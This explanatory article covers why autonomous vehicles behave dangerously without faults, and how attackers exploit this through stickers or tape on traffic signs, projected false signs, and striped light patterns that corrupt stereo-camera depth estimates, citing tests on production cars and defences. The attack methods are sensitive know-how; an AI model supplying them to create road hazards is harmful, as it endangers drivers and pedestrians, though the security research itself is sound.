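# How attackers exploit the design limits of autonomous systems to create safety hazards

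## How a machine can be dangerous when nothing has failed

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own physical actions for some or all of its task. Examples include robotaxis, drones that fly their own routes, and ordinary cars when their emergency brakes act without the driver. Safety engineers have traditionally looked for failures in such machines, such as a corrupted memory cell or a program that locks up. But an autonomous system can also behave dangerously while every part works as designed, because its sensors and specifications can't cover every situation. Low sun or an odd-looking sign may be enough to cause this. A person who knows of such a limit can create the conditions that expose it, without touching the machine or its computers.

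### One event with three possible causes

A car is travelling along a motorway with nothing ahead in its lane when its automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if a collision looks imminent, applies the brakes hard. The driver behind may run into the car and cannot tell why it braked. There are at least three distinct explanations.

A car may detect an obstacle that does not exist because a chip in its radar has failed. It can also make this kind of error when the radar works but the software classifies a road sign as a vehicle. The International Organization for Standardization gives this example in ISO 21448, its standard on road vehicles that behave dangerously without a fault (ISO, 2022). Or someone may have put an object beside the road, expecting the software to mistake it for a vehicle.

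A mechanic could find the failed chip and replace it. A mechanic would find nothing wrong with the car that misread the sign, and other cars with the same software might brake at the same spot. The mechanic would also find no fault in the case of the placed object, and whoever put it there may have taken it away by then.

A failed chip is a fault. The car industry takes its definition of a fault from ISO 26262, the older standard on malfunctions of vehicle electronics, and CCAM Taxonomy's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, repeats it: an abnormal condition, in hardware or software, that can cause a failure. A fault may be permanent, may come and go, or may pass after a moment. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fault may show up as an error, a discrepancy between a measured or computed value and the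 correct one. The error may then lead to a failure, in which a part or a whole function stops behaving as intended. A condition is usually judged abnormal by comparing it with the specification, so a software bug that makes the car depart from its specification is as much a fault as a burnt-out chip.

The misread sign points to a functional insufficiency, which is a gap in the specification or a limit on technical performance that can lead to dangerous behaviour without any fault. This insufficiency had no effect until the car met that sign on that road. The specific circumstance that activates a functional insufficiency is called its triggering condition.

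Placing the object is an attack, a deliberate act meant to make the system misbehave, through either its computers or its surroundings. "Attack" describes what a person does to the machine, while "fault" and "functional insufficiency" describe the machine itself. The car already had the weakness, and the person at the roadside deliberately supplied the object as a triggering condition.

### Gaps in the specification and limits on performance

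ISO divides functional insufficiencies into two kinds, which *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) sums up as incomplete requirements and technical limitations. A requirement is incomplete if, for example, the specification omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot process it properly. In another of the standard's examples, the specification for a cruise control does not fully define the distance to the vehicle in front, so the car follows too closely even though it meets its specification.

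An analysis of malfunctions can miss hazards caused by gaps in a system's requirements. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the safety case for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, and uses potholes as an example. If the requirements don't include adapting the car's speed to a bad surface, a car that hits a pothole at full speed has not malfunctioned. Engineers who look only for malfunctions will therefore never derive a safety measure against potholes.

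A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do. ISO mentions limited sensor range, computing power and actuation (what the brakes and steering can deliver). A system can have such a limit even when its specification is sound. Werling and colleagues imagine a requirement to detect every pedestrian within 50 metres and locate each one to within a metre along the road. No current perception system does this every time. Intensive testing will always find violations, and better engineering makes them rarer but cannot rule them out under some new combination of light, weather and clothing.

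The limit can lie in prediction rather than in the sensors. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a test car turning right at a T-junction. The car detected and tracked a pedestrian correctly but did not predict that the pedestrian would cross, and the human driver had to take over.

The distinction between the two kinds is not always clear. ISO gives limited sensor range as its example of a performance insufficiency, yet Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, treat a detection range that engineers chose badly for the intended roads as an insufficiency of specification. A sensor with too short a range could therefore be either kind, depending on whether the specification required too little range or the technology could not provide more.

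Functional insufficiencies appear to be a more common problem than faults. California's Department of Motor Vehicles publishes yearly reports of disengagements, which occur when a test vehicle leaves automated driving. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports and attributed five times as many to functional insufficiencies as to faults. *The Safety Shell* (2023) gives shares of 69% and 14%, which is about the same ratio and quite possibly based on the same count. The ratio is rough because companies describe disengagements in differing detail and often ambiguously. It also covers only the test fleets of 2021, and a disengagement is not an accident.

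### From triggering condition to harm

ISO connects these ideas in a causal chain. Applied to the misread sign, it runs as follows.

| Link | Meaning | In the braking example |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | A specific circumstance that activates an insufficiency | A road sign that, from this position, resembles a vehicle |
| Functional insufficiency | A gap in the specification or a limit on performance | The limited accuracy of the software that classifies objects |
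| Output insufficiency | An inadequate output from one element of the system | A report of a vehicle ahead |
| Hazardous behaviour | Dangerous conduct of the vehicle as a whole | Hard braking although the lane is clear |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm that the behaviour creates | A sharply slowing car in the path of the traffic behind |
| Harm | Injury to people | A rear-end collision in which someone gets hurt |

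Some chains include no output insufficiency. If the insufficiency lies in the specification of the whole vehicle's behaviour, as with the badly defined following distance, it can lead directly to hazardous behaviour even when every element delivers exactly the output its designers wanted.

Others stop early. An output insufficiency arises in a single element, perhaps a camera, and the rest of the system may absorb it. Werling and colleagues work through a car with three sensors of different types that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 test encounters the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. Allowing for the small sample, they put the probabilities of a miss at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Writing these as p₁, p₂ and p₃, the probability that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

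p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵,

or about one encounter in 91,000. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently of one another, and it would tell the manufacturer little about an object that somebody chose because it deceives two of them at once.

How long an error lasts also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that if a perception system misses an obstacle for an instant and brakes a little late, it can compensate by braking harder. If it keeps missing the obstacle as the car approaches, eventually no braking will be hard enough. They criticise ISO's chain for not accounting for such sequences of errors, and propose specifying, for instance, the total time for which a system may lose sight of an obstacle during an approach.

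A hazard leads to harm only if the surroundings allow the behaviour to hurt someone and the people involved fail to bring the situation under control. Hard braking with no traffic behind, for instance, will probably injure nobody. ISO gives the example of a motorway assistant that steers and controls the speed while the driver supervises, and a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs in this example only if one triggering condition sends the car along a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and another triggering condition prevents the camera from detecting the inattention.

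The circumstances of a dangerous event can affect what the machine perceives, how severe the outcome is, or both. As Czarnecki and Kuwajima explain, the colour of an obstacle affects the camera image but not how bad a collision would be. Road friction doesn't affect the image, but it greatly affects the outcome. The presence of the obstacle affects both. In an accident these circumstances come together by chance, whereas an attacker can choose the trigger and where to place it.

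### Attacks through the surroundings and break-ins

*Too Afraid to Drive* (Wan, Shen and colleagues, 2022) examines attacks that make a self-driving car over-cautious, such as by causing it to stop for good on an empty road or give up a necessary lane change. The attacker can leave cardboard boxes or a parked bicycle at the roadside, walk along the pavement, or drive a car nearby, but cannot alter anything inside the target vehicle. The objects look innocent and break no traffic rule. These attacks need not deceive the sensors, because the car may correctly detect a box beside the road and still make the mistake of stopping for it.

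In a break-in, the attacker runs malicious software on the vehicle's computers or changes the sensor data as it passes through them. Part of the system then no longer does what its makers built it to do, which is a fault in the sense used above. The cardboard box introduces no fault, and anyone who inspected the software afterwards would find it exactly as the manufacturer left it.

Spoofing means feeding a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as real. The attacker uses electronics but needs no access to the vehicle's computers, because the false signal arrives from outside by the same route as a genuine one. *SoK* (2022), a survey of research on attacks against the AI in self-driving cars, groups sensor attacks with altered objects in the physical layer. Of the attacks in the survey, 63.0% worked through the physical world and 27.8% through signals to the sensors. Only 11.1%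 used the cyber layer, which includes malware and other compromised software.

These shares measure what researchers published, and criminals may prefer other attacks. They also come from a specialised area of security research. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) covers vehicle security more broadly, with communication networks as a separate layer, and finds that conventional cybersecurity has received much more attention than the physical layer. An attacker who doesn't break into the computers may still know how they work. Two thirds of the attacks in *SoK* assumed complete knowledge of the target system, including the design of the AI component under attack.

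Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour an attacker provokes can also occur naturally, and to that extent they are studying an ordinary safety problem. But an attacker can make it happen more often, control it and choose where it occurs. A needless emergency stop is worse on a motorway ramp than in a quiet street, and a stationary car does more harm in front of a fire station than in most other places.

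### Whether a design limit is itself a fault

Not everyone accepts that a misread sign and a failed chip are different kinds of problem. A car that brakes because it misread a road sign has gone wrong by any ordinary standard, and its design led to the mistake, so the design could be called faulty.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines failure relative to a system's function, meaning what people intend the system to do. A system can therefore fail by departing from its specification or by complying with a specification that did not adequately describe the function. The paper calls the cause of an error a fault. Development faults include omissions from the specification and deliberate compromises that developers make to save money or preserve performance. If a manufacturer fits a short-range sensor to keep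 the price down, and its cars then hit things that the sensor could not detect in time, the manufacturer has, under this definition, introduced a fault deliberately but without malice.

The scheme has an equivalent for nearly everything in ISO's chain. A fault may lie dormant until a particular input, called the activation pattern, makes it active, much as a triggering condition activates an insufficiency. An internal fault that allows something external to harm the system is a vulnerability, and a malicious external fault is an attack. The scheme can therefore describe all three explanations of the braking car. In the first, the chip has a hardware fault. In the second, the road sign activates a dormant development fault, and in the third, the person with the object exploits that same fault as a vulnerability.

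ISO's older standard, ISO 26262, gives the objection some support. Its guide, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), attributes systematic faults, the kind that software has, to "design or specification issues". A note in Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software manual that reproduces the standard's terms, distinguishes performing a function as required from performing it as specified, and concludes that an incorrect specification can result in a failure. But Part 10 expressly excludes nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when working normally, and much of ISO 21448 concerns nominal performance.

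ISO 21448 acknowledges in its introduction that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. It treats them separately for a practical reason. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, whereas insufficiencies need their own measures. This is a reasonable argument for having two procedures, but it does not show that insufficiencies and faults are different in kind, nor does the argument depend on such a difference.

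Werling and colleagues agree about the measures but are much less happy with the separation between functional safety, covered by ISO 26262, and "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), which ISO 21448 defines as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. As they read it, engineers following ISO 26262 should resolve every error they find, which is impossible for a perception system that will always miss something. Yet keeping two frameworks consistent takes extra work. The division causes little trouble while a driver supervises. In a lane-keeping system, for example, a simple cap on steering force prevents swerves too violent for the driver to correct, and the driver corrects any gentle drift that remains. Once the driver is allowed to look away, the same perception software has to meet strict demands on both faults and performance. Werling and colleagues add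 that other industries already count a sensor's insufficiency as part of functional safety. Their own framework avoids both terms.

Researchers do not agree on how to use the word "fault". Possenti and colleagues, writing in November 2026, apply it to rain and fog as well as to damaged hardware, but note that the strict ISO definition is narrower. Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that insufficiencies lead to "safety faults". Fu and colleagues complain that earlier proposals for improving automated driving mix faults and insufficiencies.

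### What depends on the choice of words

The two problems need different remedies, whatever they are called. A car with two identical radars can keep working if a chip in one of them fails. But if both radars feed identical software, both will probably report a sign as a vehicle. Avižienis and colleagues, who call both problems faults, make the same distinction. In their scheme, duplicate channels of one design protect against hardware that fails independently, while a reproducible development fault requires separately designed channels. Fu and colleagues tried this approach in simulation with three driving programs, Baidu Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot. Their results suggest that handing control to another program at the right moment, even a less advanced one, can overcome an insufficiency in the first.

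Established safety mechanisms also handle faults far better than design limits. Error-correcting codes respond to corrupted memory, and watchdog circuits, which check that a computer is still running properly, respond to a frozen program. Neither responds when fault-free software wrongly reports a vehicle with high confidence.

A component's safety rating can decide whether anyone examines it. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the hazards that malfunctions could cause, and the lowest rating, "quality management", brings no special safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm (2026), reports a persistent belief that components with this rating cannot be dangerous. Its counterexample is a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads.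 Because the driver remains responsible for the car, the analysis of malfunctions gave unintended activation the lowest rating. A second analysis, of limitations that can cause harm without a malfunction, found that the perception software might wrongly judge a road suitable and prompt drivers to let go when the car still needed steering, possibly causing severe injuries. The example shows how an analysis of malfunctions can miss a hazard, but not how large the risk is, because Abbaspour and colleagues assumed that it exceeded the acceptable level.

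For deliberate triggers, the narrow meaning of "fault" is useful because it directs attention to what the attacker is using. There may be no defective part to replace and no intruder to lock out, in which case the manufacturer has to change how the car responds to something anyone can leave beside a road. Safety and security departments can easily both overlook that work, because ISO 21448 does not apply to cybersecurity threats, and security staff who think of an attack as a break-in have little reason to test a car against cardboard boxes.

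## Altered traffic signs and commercial cars

An attacker can reach a traffic sign without going near the car. Since 2017, researchers have repeatedly shown that a few stickers can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. But almost all of them tested networks from academic research, and a production car contains much more than a network. When a group based mainly at the University of California, Irvine, tried the published attacks on four production cars, most attempts failed, but two versions defeated one car's stop-sign recognition every time.

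### How a camera and a network read a sign

Menon (2026) explains in *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* that sign recognition starts with a camera and can fail simply because something covers the sensor or the sign. The camera produces a stream of still frames, each a grid of numbers for colour and brightness. A neural network, which is a program with a very large number of internal values adjusted in training to fit example pictures, converts the grid into a score for each type of sign on a fixed list. The car reports the type with the highest score. Because the list is fixed, an altered sign can only change which type the car reports, whereas machines guided by language models may treat written words as orders.

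A classifier labels a picture that consists mostly of one sign. A detector takes a whole street scene, finds the areas worth labelling, draws a box around each and labels it. Cars need detectors because their cameras capture whole scenes.

A sign detector learns whatever features distinguish the sign types in its training pictures, and people may rely on different ones. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues generated pictures of stop signs with one feature missing and showed them to 100 people and a detector. When the missing feature was the word "STOP", people recognised 19% of the pictures as stop signs, while the detector recognised 82%.

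An adversarial example is an input that someone has adjusted so that a network gets it wrong. Suppose a classifier f gives an image x its correct label y. The attacker looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y, or such that f(x + δ) is one particular wrong label. The change can be small because the attacker chooses each part of it for its effect on the network's scores. Many slight pushes in one direction can raise the wrong label's score above the right one's, while the effects of the same amount of random dirt would mostly cancel out. In ISO's terms, the network's sensitivity to such changes is a performance insufficiency and the altered sign is the triggering condition.

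### Stickers and tape

An attacker can alter every pixel of a digital image by an invisible amount, but attacking a real sign on a street is harder. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, list the obstacles: the attacker can't alter the background, a camera may not register faint changes, printers get colours slightly wrong, and the distance and angle change continuously as the car approaches. Their alterations therefore had to be visible, so the researchers made them resemble graffiti, which most people ignore.

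Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. Their classifier, which was trained to recognize 17 American signs and labelled 91% of ordinary test images correctly, classified the sign as a 45 mph limit in every photograph. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and the classifier misclassified it the same way in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Some of the errors were narrow, such as the one from 5 feet away at an angle of 45 degrees, where the speed limit scored 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31.

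The set-up favoured the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier, knew everything about it, and cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. When they cropped less carefully, the classifier produced the wrong label they intended 70% of the time on average, although it still misclassified the stop sign in 90% of cases.

In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran the same pictures and videos through two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Both found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suggested three reasons. Close cropping removes most of the effect of distance and slant, so the stickers had hardly been tested against either. The classifier also worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, in which an attacker needs to change very little. And a detector's boxes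 are never quite centred on the object, so the pattern keeps shifting within the area that the network labels. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object.

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), from Eykholt's group, described posters and stickers that made a YOLO detector overlook an object from up to 30 feet away. It also gave preliminary results for stickers that made the detector detect objects that weren't there. Researchers now call the first a hiding attack and the second an appearing attack. The paper left open whether either would work on a real autonomous vehicle.

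In 2020 the security firm McAfee showed that a strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign could make production cars read the limit as 85 mph. The cars were a 2016 Tesla Model S and Model X with camera technology from Mobileye. Tesla had stopped using that technology in 2016, according to CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape*. McAfee's early tests of Tesla's own replacement did not reveal the same weakness, InsideEVs reported, but many of the older cars were still on the road. The demonstration left it unclear whether McAfee had found a general problem or a flaw in one camera system.

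### Published attacks on four production cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security symposium, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested such attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. Earlier tests of commercial systems had each covered a single model, sometimes an unnamed one. Wang and colleagues listed five models, including one they had not tested, so that nobody could match a weakness to a manufacturer. They estimate that their tests covered at least 33% of the commercial sign recognition systems sold in the country in 2023.

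An attacker rarely has the network from a production car, so they must design the altered sign on a substitute and hope it also works on the car. Wang and colleagues therefore chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between networks in physical tests. One came from Eykholt's group, and other teams published the other two in 2019 and 2022. Wang's team made versions of the attacks using two substitute detectors, a YOLO model and Faster R-CNN, and applied them to stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. They tested outdoors on sunny afternoons and counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign.

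Wang and colleagues found that two of 30 combinations of attack and car function worked, or 6.67%. Both worked in every run against the stop-sign function of the same car. That function was considerably easier to fool than academic networks usually are when the attacker has only a substitute network to work with. The inventors of the 2022 attack had reported success against a production car, but in the new tests this result did not extend to other representative models.

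The low overall rate is not good evidence that the other cars are secure. All three attacks were several years old, and none had been designed with access to the networks in the cars. Someone who bought one of these cars could test many signs on it before putting one beside a road. The result does mean that a manufacturer can't learn much about its own car from an attack on an academic network or a competitor's car.

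### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues also found a difference between the cars and the academic networks that may explain part of the result. When they showed a stop sign for one second and then hid it, three of the four cars still had it in memory 60 seconds later. They call this spatial memorization. Once a car has detected a sign, it stores the type and location until it no longer needs to respond, for instance because it has passed the spot. The design makes sense in ordinary traffic, where a lorry may block the view of a stop sign just as the car gets close.

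Hiding a sign is much harder when the car stores the signs it detects, because the attack has to work at every point in the approach where the car could detect and store the sign. A false sign has to fool the car only once, since the error then stays in the car's memory.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this by dividing a car's approach to a sign into two halves. Suppose an altered stop sign is visible to the network in the far half and hidden in the near half. Its hiding rate averages 50% over the approach, but the attack fails because the car stored the sign in the far half. A false sign that the network never detects in the far half and always detects in the near half also averages 50%, but that attack succeeds every time.

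Their two success measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, turn this into a calculation. They divide the approach into segments of length v × t, where v is the car's speed and t is the minimum time it needs to memorise a sign. Let hⱼ be the probability that the attack prevents the car from memorising the real sign in segment j, and aⱼ the probability that the car memorises a false sign there. In simplified form, with m independent segments,

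SysHA = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₘ).

Suppose a car captures 30 frames as it approaches a sign, detection in each frame is independent, and the car memorises the sign after detecting it in a single frame. An attack that hides a stop sign with 90% probability in each frame would hide it in all 30 with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. A false sign that the network detects with only 10% probability in each frame would be memorised with probability 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. To have an even chance of hiding the stop sign in every frame, the attacker would need a success rate of 97.7% per frame.

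Real frames are not independent, because two frames taken a fraction of a second apart show nearly the same view in nearly the same light. An attack that works in one will probably work in the next. This gives the hiding attack fewer separate chances to fail, but it also gives the false sign fewer separate chances to succeed. A car might also require more than one detection before it stores a sign. The following table keeps the rates of 90% and 10% per frame and changes only the assumptions about independence and the number of detections required.

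| Assumption about the 30 frames | Hiding attack succeeds | False sign succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, one detection is enough | 4% | 96% |
| Five blocks of six identical frames, one detection is enough | 59% | 41% |
| All frames identical, one detection is enough | 90% | 10% |
| Independent, two detections in a row needed | 77% | 23% |

The false sign's advantage in the first row is therefore fragile, because it depends on how similar the frames are and on how quickly the car commits a sign to memory, which outsiders can only estimate. A weaker rule still holds: if a hiding attack and a false sign have the same success rate in every segment, the hiding attack is never easier.

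Some published success rates are much lower when the new measures are applied to earlier research. For hiding attacks with full knowledge of the network, the average fell from about 56% to about 7%. For attacks designed on a substitute network, the average was about 13%. Some refinements that had seemed to raise an attack's success rate by more than 20 percentage points raised it by about one point after accounting for memory. In some cases, a hiding attack had appeared easier under the older measures than the appearing attack from the same paper, although it was much harder.

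Wang and colleagues describe memorization as one potential major factor in the attacks' poor results on commercial cars. Their caution is justified, because they could not disable the memory in a car and repeat the test. The cars also differ from the academic networks in their cameras, image processing and training data, and any of these differences could have made an attack fail.

### What later tests have added

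If memory favours false signs, appearing attacks should do better on production cars than hiding attacks did. Ma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the four-car study, tested appearing attacks on cars from two leading brands. They used printed images meant to be recognised as a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign. Each car drove past ten times in each arrangement while an experimenter inside watched the displays. Between runs, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

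This fits the prediction but is not a clean test of it, because the cars and sign types differed from those in the earlier study and the attack was newer and better. Across eight detectors, it succeeded in an average of 82.7% of cases, compared with 17.0% for an appearing attack from 2019. Ma and colleagues warn that two systems and two sign types may not represent other cars. The disguise was good but not perfect, since 21% of the 121 people they surveyed thought the images contained a real sign.

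Most other recent work has returned to testing networks and simulators. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) altered only the edges of signs and tested the changes on academic models. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) used infrared light, and in its digital tests classifiers mistook stop signs and speed limit signs for other signs. These studies show more ways a network can fail, but the four-car study gives little reason to assume that a given car will fail in the same way.

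Simulator tests at least include the car's driving decisions. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a complete driving program stopped for a pattern on the road only when the researchers had adjusted the pattern to the simulated lighting. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a car stopped when simulated pedestrians carried false stop-sign patterns, partly because the pedestrians' presence already made it slow down.

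Defences have improved in the laboratory, but usually with drawbacks. Ma and colleagues tried three programs that look for suspicious patches in the camera image. The most effective reduced their attack's success rate to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of genuine signs, too few for a manufacturer to sell a car that used it. The one that interfered least preserved 97% of genuine detections but gave little protection, since the attack still succeeded 83% of the time.

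Comparing two networks seems more promising. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle approached an altered stop sign from 50 metres away. The sign fooled the object detector at 25 and 20 metres, but a second network, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still detected it, and this disagreement revealed the attack. The sign was designed to fool only the first network, so one designed to fool both would be a harder test. Better training also helps. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), classifiers correctly read a speed limit sign with paper strips on it in 6 of 16 photographs, and in 12 after training with a new method. The camera was never more than about 4.6 metres from the sign, and a moving car that close would be reading the sign very late.

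Manufacturers have given little public response. Wang and colleagues informed the companies concerned and kept their names out of the paper, which protects drivers of the affected model but also prevents outsiders from checking whether anyone has fixed the flaw. Ars Technica's *Signs from above* reports an experiment at Ben-Gurion University in which a drone projected a false sign, and a driver-assistance camera accepted it after only 100 milliseconds. Mobileye replied that this wasn't spoofing, because a human would also read the sign. The argument has some force for a forged sign that stands beside the road all day, since a human driver would probably obey it too, but it is less convincing for a sign that appears too briefly for many drivers to see.

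### When a misread sign becomes a hazard

In the tests by Wang's group and Ma's group, an attack succeeded if the dashboard showed the wrong sign or no sign. A wrong icon is an output insufficiency. If the car only displays signs and the driver controls the speed, the driver can look at the road and ignore the icon. The misread sign in McAfee's test mattered more because the cruise control acted on it and the car accelerated.

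Even a car that acts on signs needs time to respond. Ma and colleagues tested several false stop signs in a driving simulator. Their own design made the car stop in all ten trials, while three earlier designs never did. The simulated car recognised the earlier signs only at short range, too late to affect its decision. A test that records whether a network misreads a sign, but not from how far away, can therefore overstate the danger.

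An attentive driver can correct some of these errors. McAfee said its finding was not a serious risk to motorists, and the researcher at the wheel slowed the car safely, according to Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020). But the researcher expected the error, while an ordinary driver would have to notice the acceleration and recognise it as wrong. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway leaves even less time, because the vehicle behind becomes a danger as soon as the car brakes. When a stop sign is hidden from the car, the driver can usually still read the sign but may not realise that the car has missed it.

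Cars can also check signs against map data. A car with speed limits in its map can reject a reading of 85 mph on a 35 mph street, and a stop sign stored in the map remains there even if someone puts stickers on the real one. Maps can complicate testing, though, because a car may display a sign that its camera never recognised, and Wang and colleagues had to check for this. Maps offer the least protection where the road has changed since the last update. Temporary speed limits at roadworks are meant to differ from those in the map, so a car that always used the map would ignore them.

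If a car has no driver, the manufacturer has to decide in advance what the car should do when the camera and the map give different speed limits. Always choosing the lower limit would have prevented the acceleration in McAfee's test, but a false 5 km/h sign could then make the car slow to that speed on a motorway. Slowing gradually while the car looks for other evidence, such as the speed of the surrounding traffic, would reduce the risk of a rear-end collision, but the car would drive too fast for a while whenever the lower limit was real.

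## False distances from stereo cameras and lidar

A car that misreads a traffic sign can still keep clear of the vehicle in front, because it measures distances separately. Many autonomous systems measure distance with a stereo camera, which compares images from two lenses side by side, or with lidar, which times the reflections of laser pulses. Either can report a wrong distance even when all its parts work properly. In recent tests, a pattern of light triggered a driving program's emergency braking, and laser pulses from the roadside made a small self-driving vehicle run into an inflatable car.

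### How two lenses give a distance

A nearby object appears in clearly different positions in the two images of a stereo camera, and a distant object in almost the same position. The software finds the same point in both images, measures the shift between them in pixels, and calculates

depth = focal length × camera spacing ÷ shift.

Focal length in pixels describes how strongly the lens magnifies. If the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 0.12 metres apart, their product is 1,000 × 0.12 = 120. A point that shifts by 12 pixels is then 120 / 12 = 10 metres away, and one that shifts by 6 pixels is 20 metres away.

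The hard part is finding the same point twice. For each pixel x in the left image, the software tries a range of shifts d and gives each a matching cost C(x, d), which is low when the two small areas of image look alike. It then picks the shift with the lowest cost. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why a repeating pattern upsets this. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, the cost repeats as well:

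C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for any whole number n.

Suppose the camera described above faces a striped surface 10 metres away, and the stripes repeat every 4 pixels. A match that is wrong by a whole stripe then fits almost as well as the correct one.

| Stripe that the software matches | Shift | Calculated distance |
|---|---|---|
| Two stripes off, towards a smaller shift | 4 pixels | 30 m |
| One stripe off, towards a smaller shift | 8 pixels | 15 m |
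| The correct stripe | 12 pixels | 10 m |
| One stripe off, towards a larger shift | 16 pixels | 7.5 m |
| Two stripes off, towards a larger shift | 20 pixels | 6 m |

The errors are unequal because depth is inversely proportional to the shift. At 10 metres, a mistake of one stripe adds 5 metres in one direction and subtracts 2.5 in the other. When the car has halved its distance to the surface, the true shift and the stripe spacing have both doubled, so the same mistake gives 7.5 or 3.75 metres instead of 5. The false distance shrinks in proportion to the true one, so a check for sudden jumps might not detect the error.

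Repetition doesn't always cause an error, because the correct match is still among the candidates. In one example from *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern was measured at 7.1 metres when it was actually 7 metres away. An error occurs only when the system matches the wrong stripe. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample a scene in pixels and to their calibration. Plausibly, both steps slightly distort the stripes, and differently in each image, so a wrong match sometimes scores better than the right one.

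### Braking for a pattern of light

Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two widely used matching algorithms (BM and SGBM), three deep learning models (PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch) and a model that combines stereo images with lidar (SGM-DDC). They also tested two popular commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. With the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

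The learned models had a similar weakness to the older algorithms, although the attack used simple repeating patterns and no machine learning. Other attacks on learned models take more preparation. For example, *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-Scale* (Zhao, Huai and colleagues, 2026) optimised a pattern in fine detail so that the target blended into its background in the depth estimate.

University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a driving test in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern caused the perception system behind it to place part of the vehicle closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular automated driving framework. The attack was also feasible at up to 40 km/h in the CARLA driving simulator,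 but it is less certain how reliably it would work on a real car at that speed.

Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using the similarity scores that the matching process already produces. On an ordinary surface, one shift should score clearly best, but in the striped example several are nearly tied. Software can treat a near-tie as a warning and suppress the doubtful distance. The team also changed the learned models so that they respond differently to such patterns. After suppressing a false distance, the car still needs another source for the true distance to that part of the scene.

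The same problem can arise without an attacker, for instance at a fence with regular slats. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that this is why "it becomes a safety problem". In ISO's terms, the fence and the projected pattern are triggering conditions for the same performance insufficiency, so a fix for one should help with the other.

Stripes are only one way to cause a false match. *DoubleStar* (2021) used bright lights that the software paired wrongly, making a nonexistent obstacle appear close to the camera. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) describes a scratch on one lens of a commercial stereo camera that made it report a surface about 2 metres away when the real one was at 21 metres. The undamaged second lens did not prevent the error because a stereo camera needs both images to calculate distance. Scratching a lens requires access to the vehicle, unlike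 putting a pattern on a wall or another car.

Cameras can also fail at an earlier stage, when they merge several exposures into one high-dynamic-range image, a step that assumes steady lighting. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light to break that assumption and darken or wash out the merged image. The weakness is again in signal processing rather than in a learned model.

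### Why lidar accepts light it did not send

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and waits for the echo. Light travels to the object and back, so the distance is

d = c × t ÷ 2,

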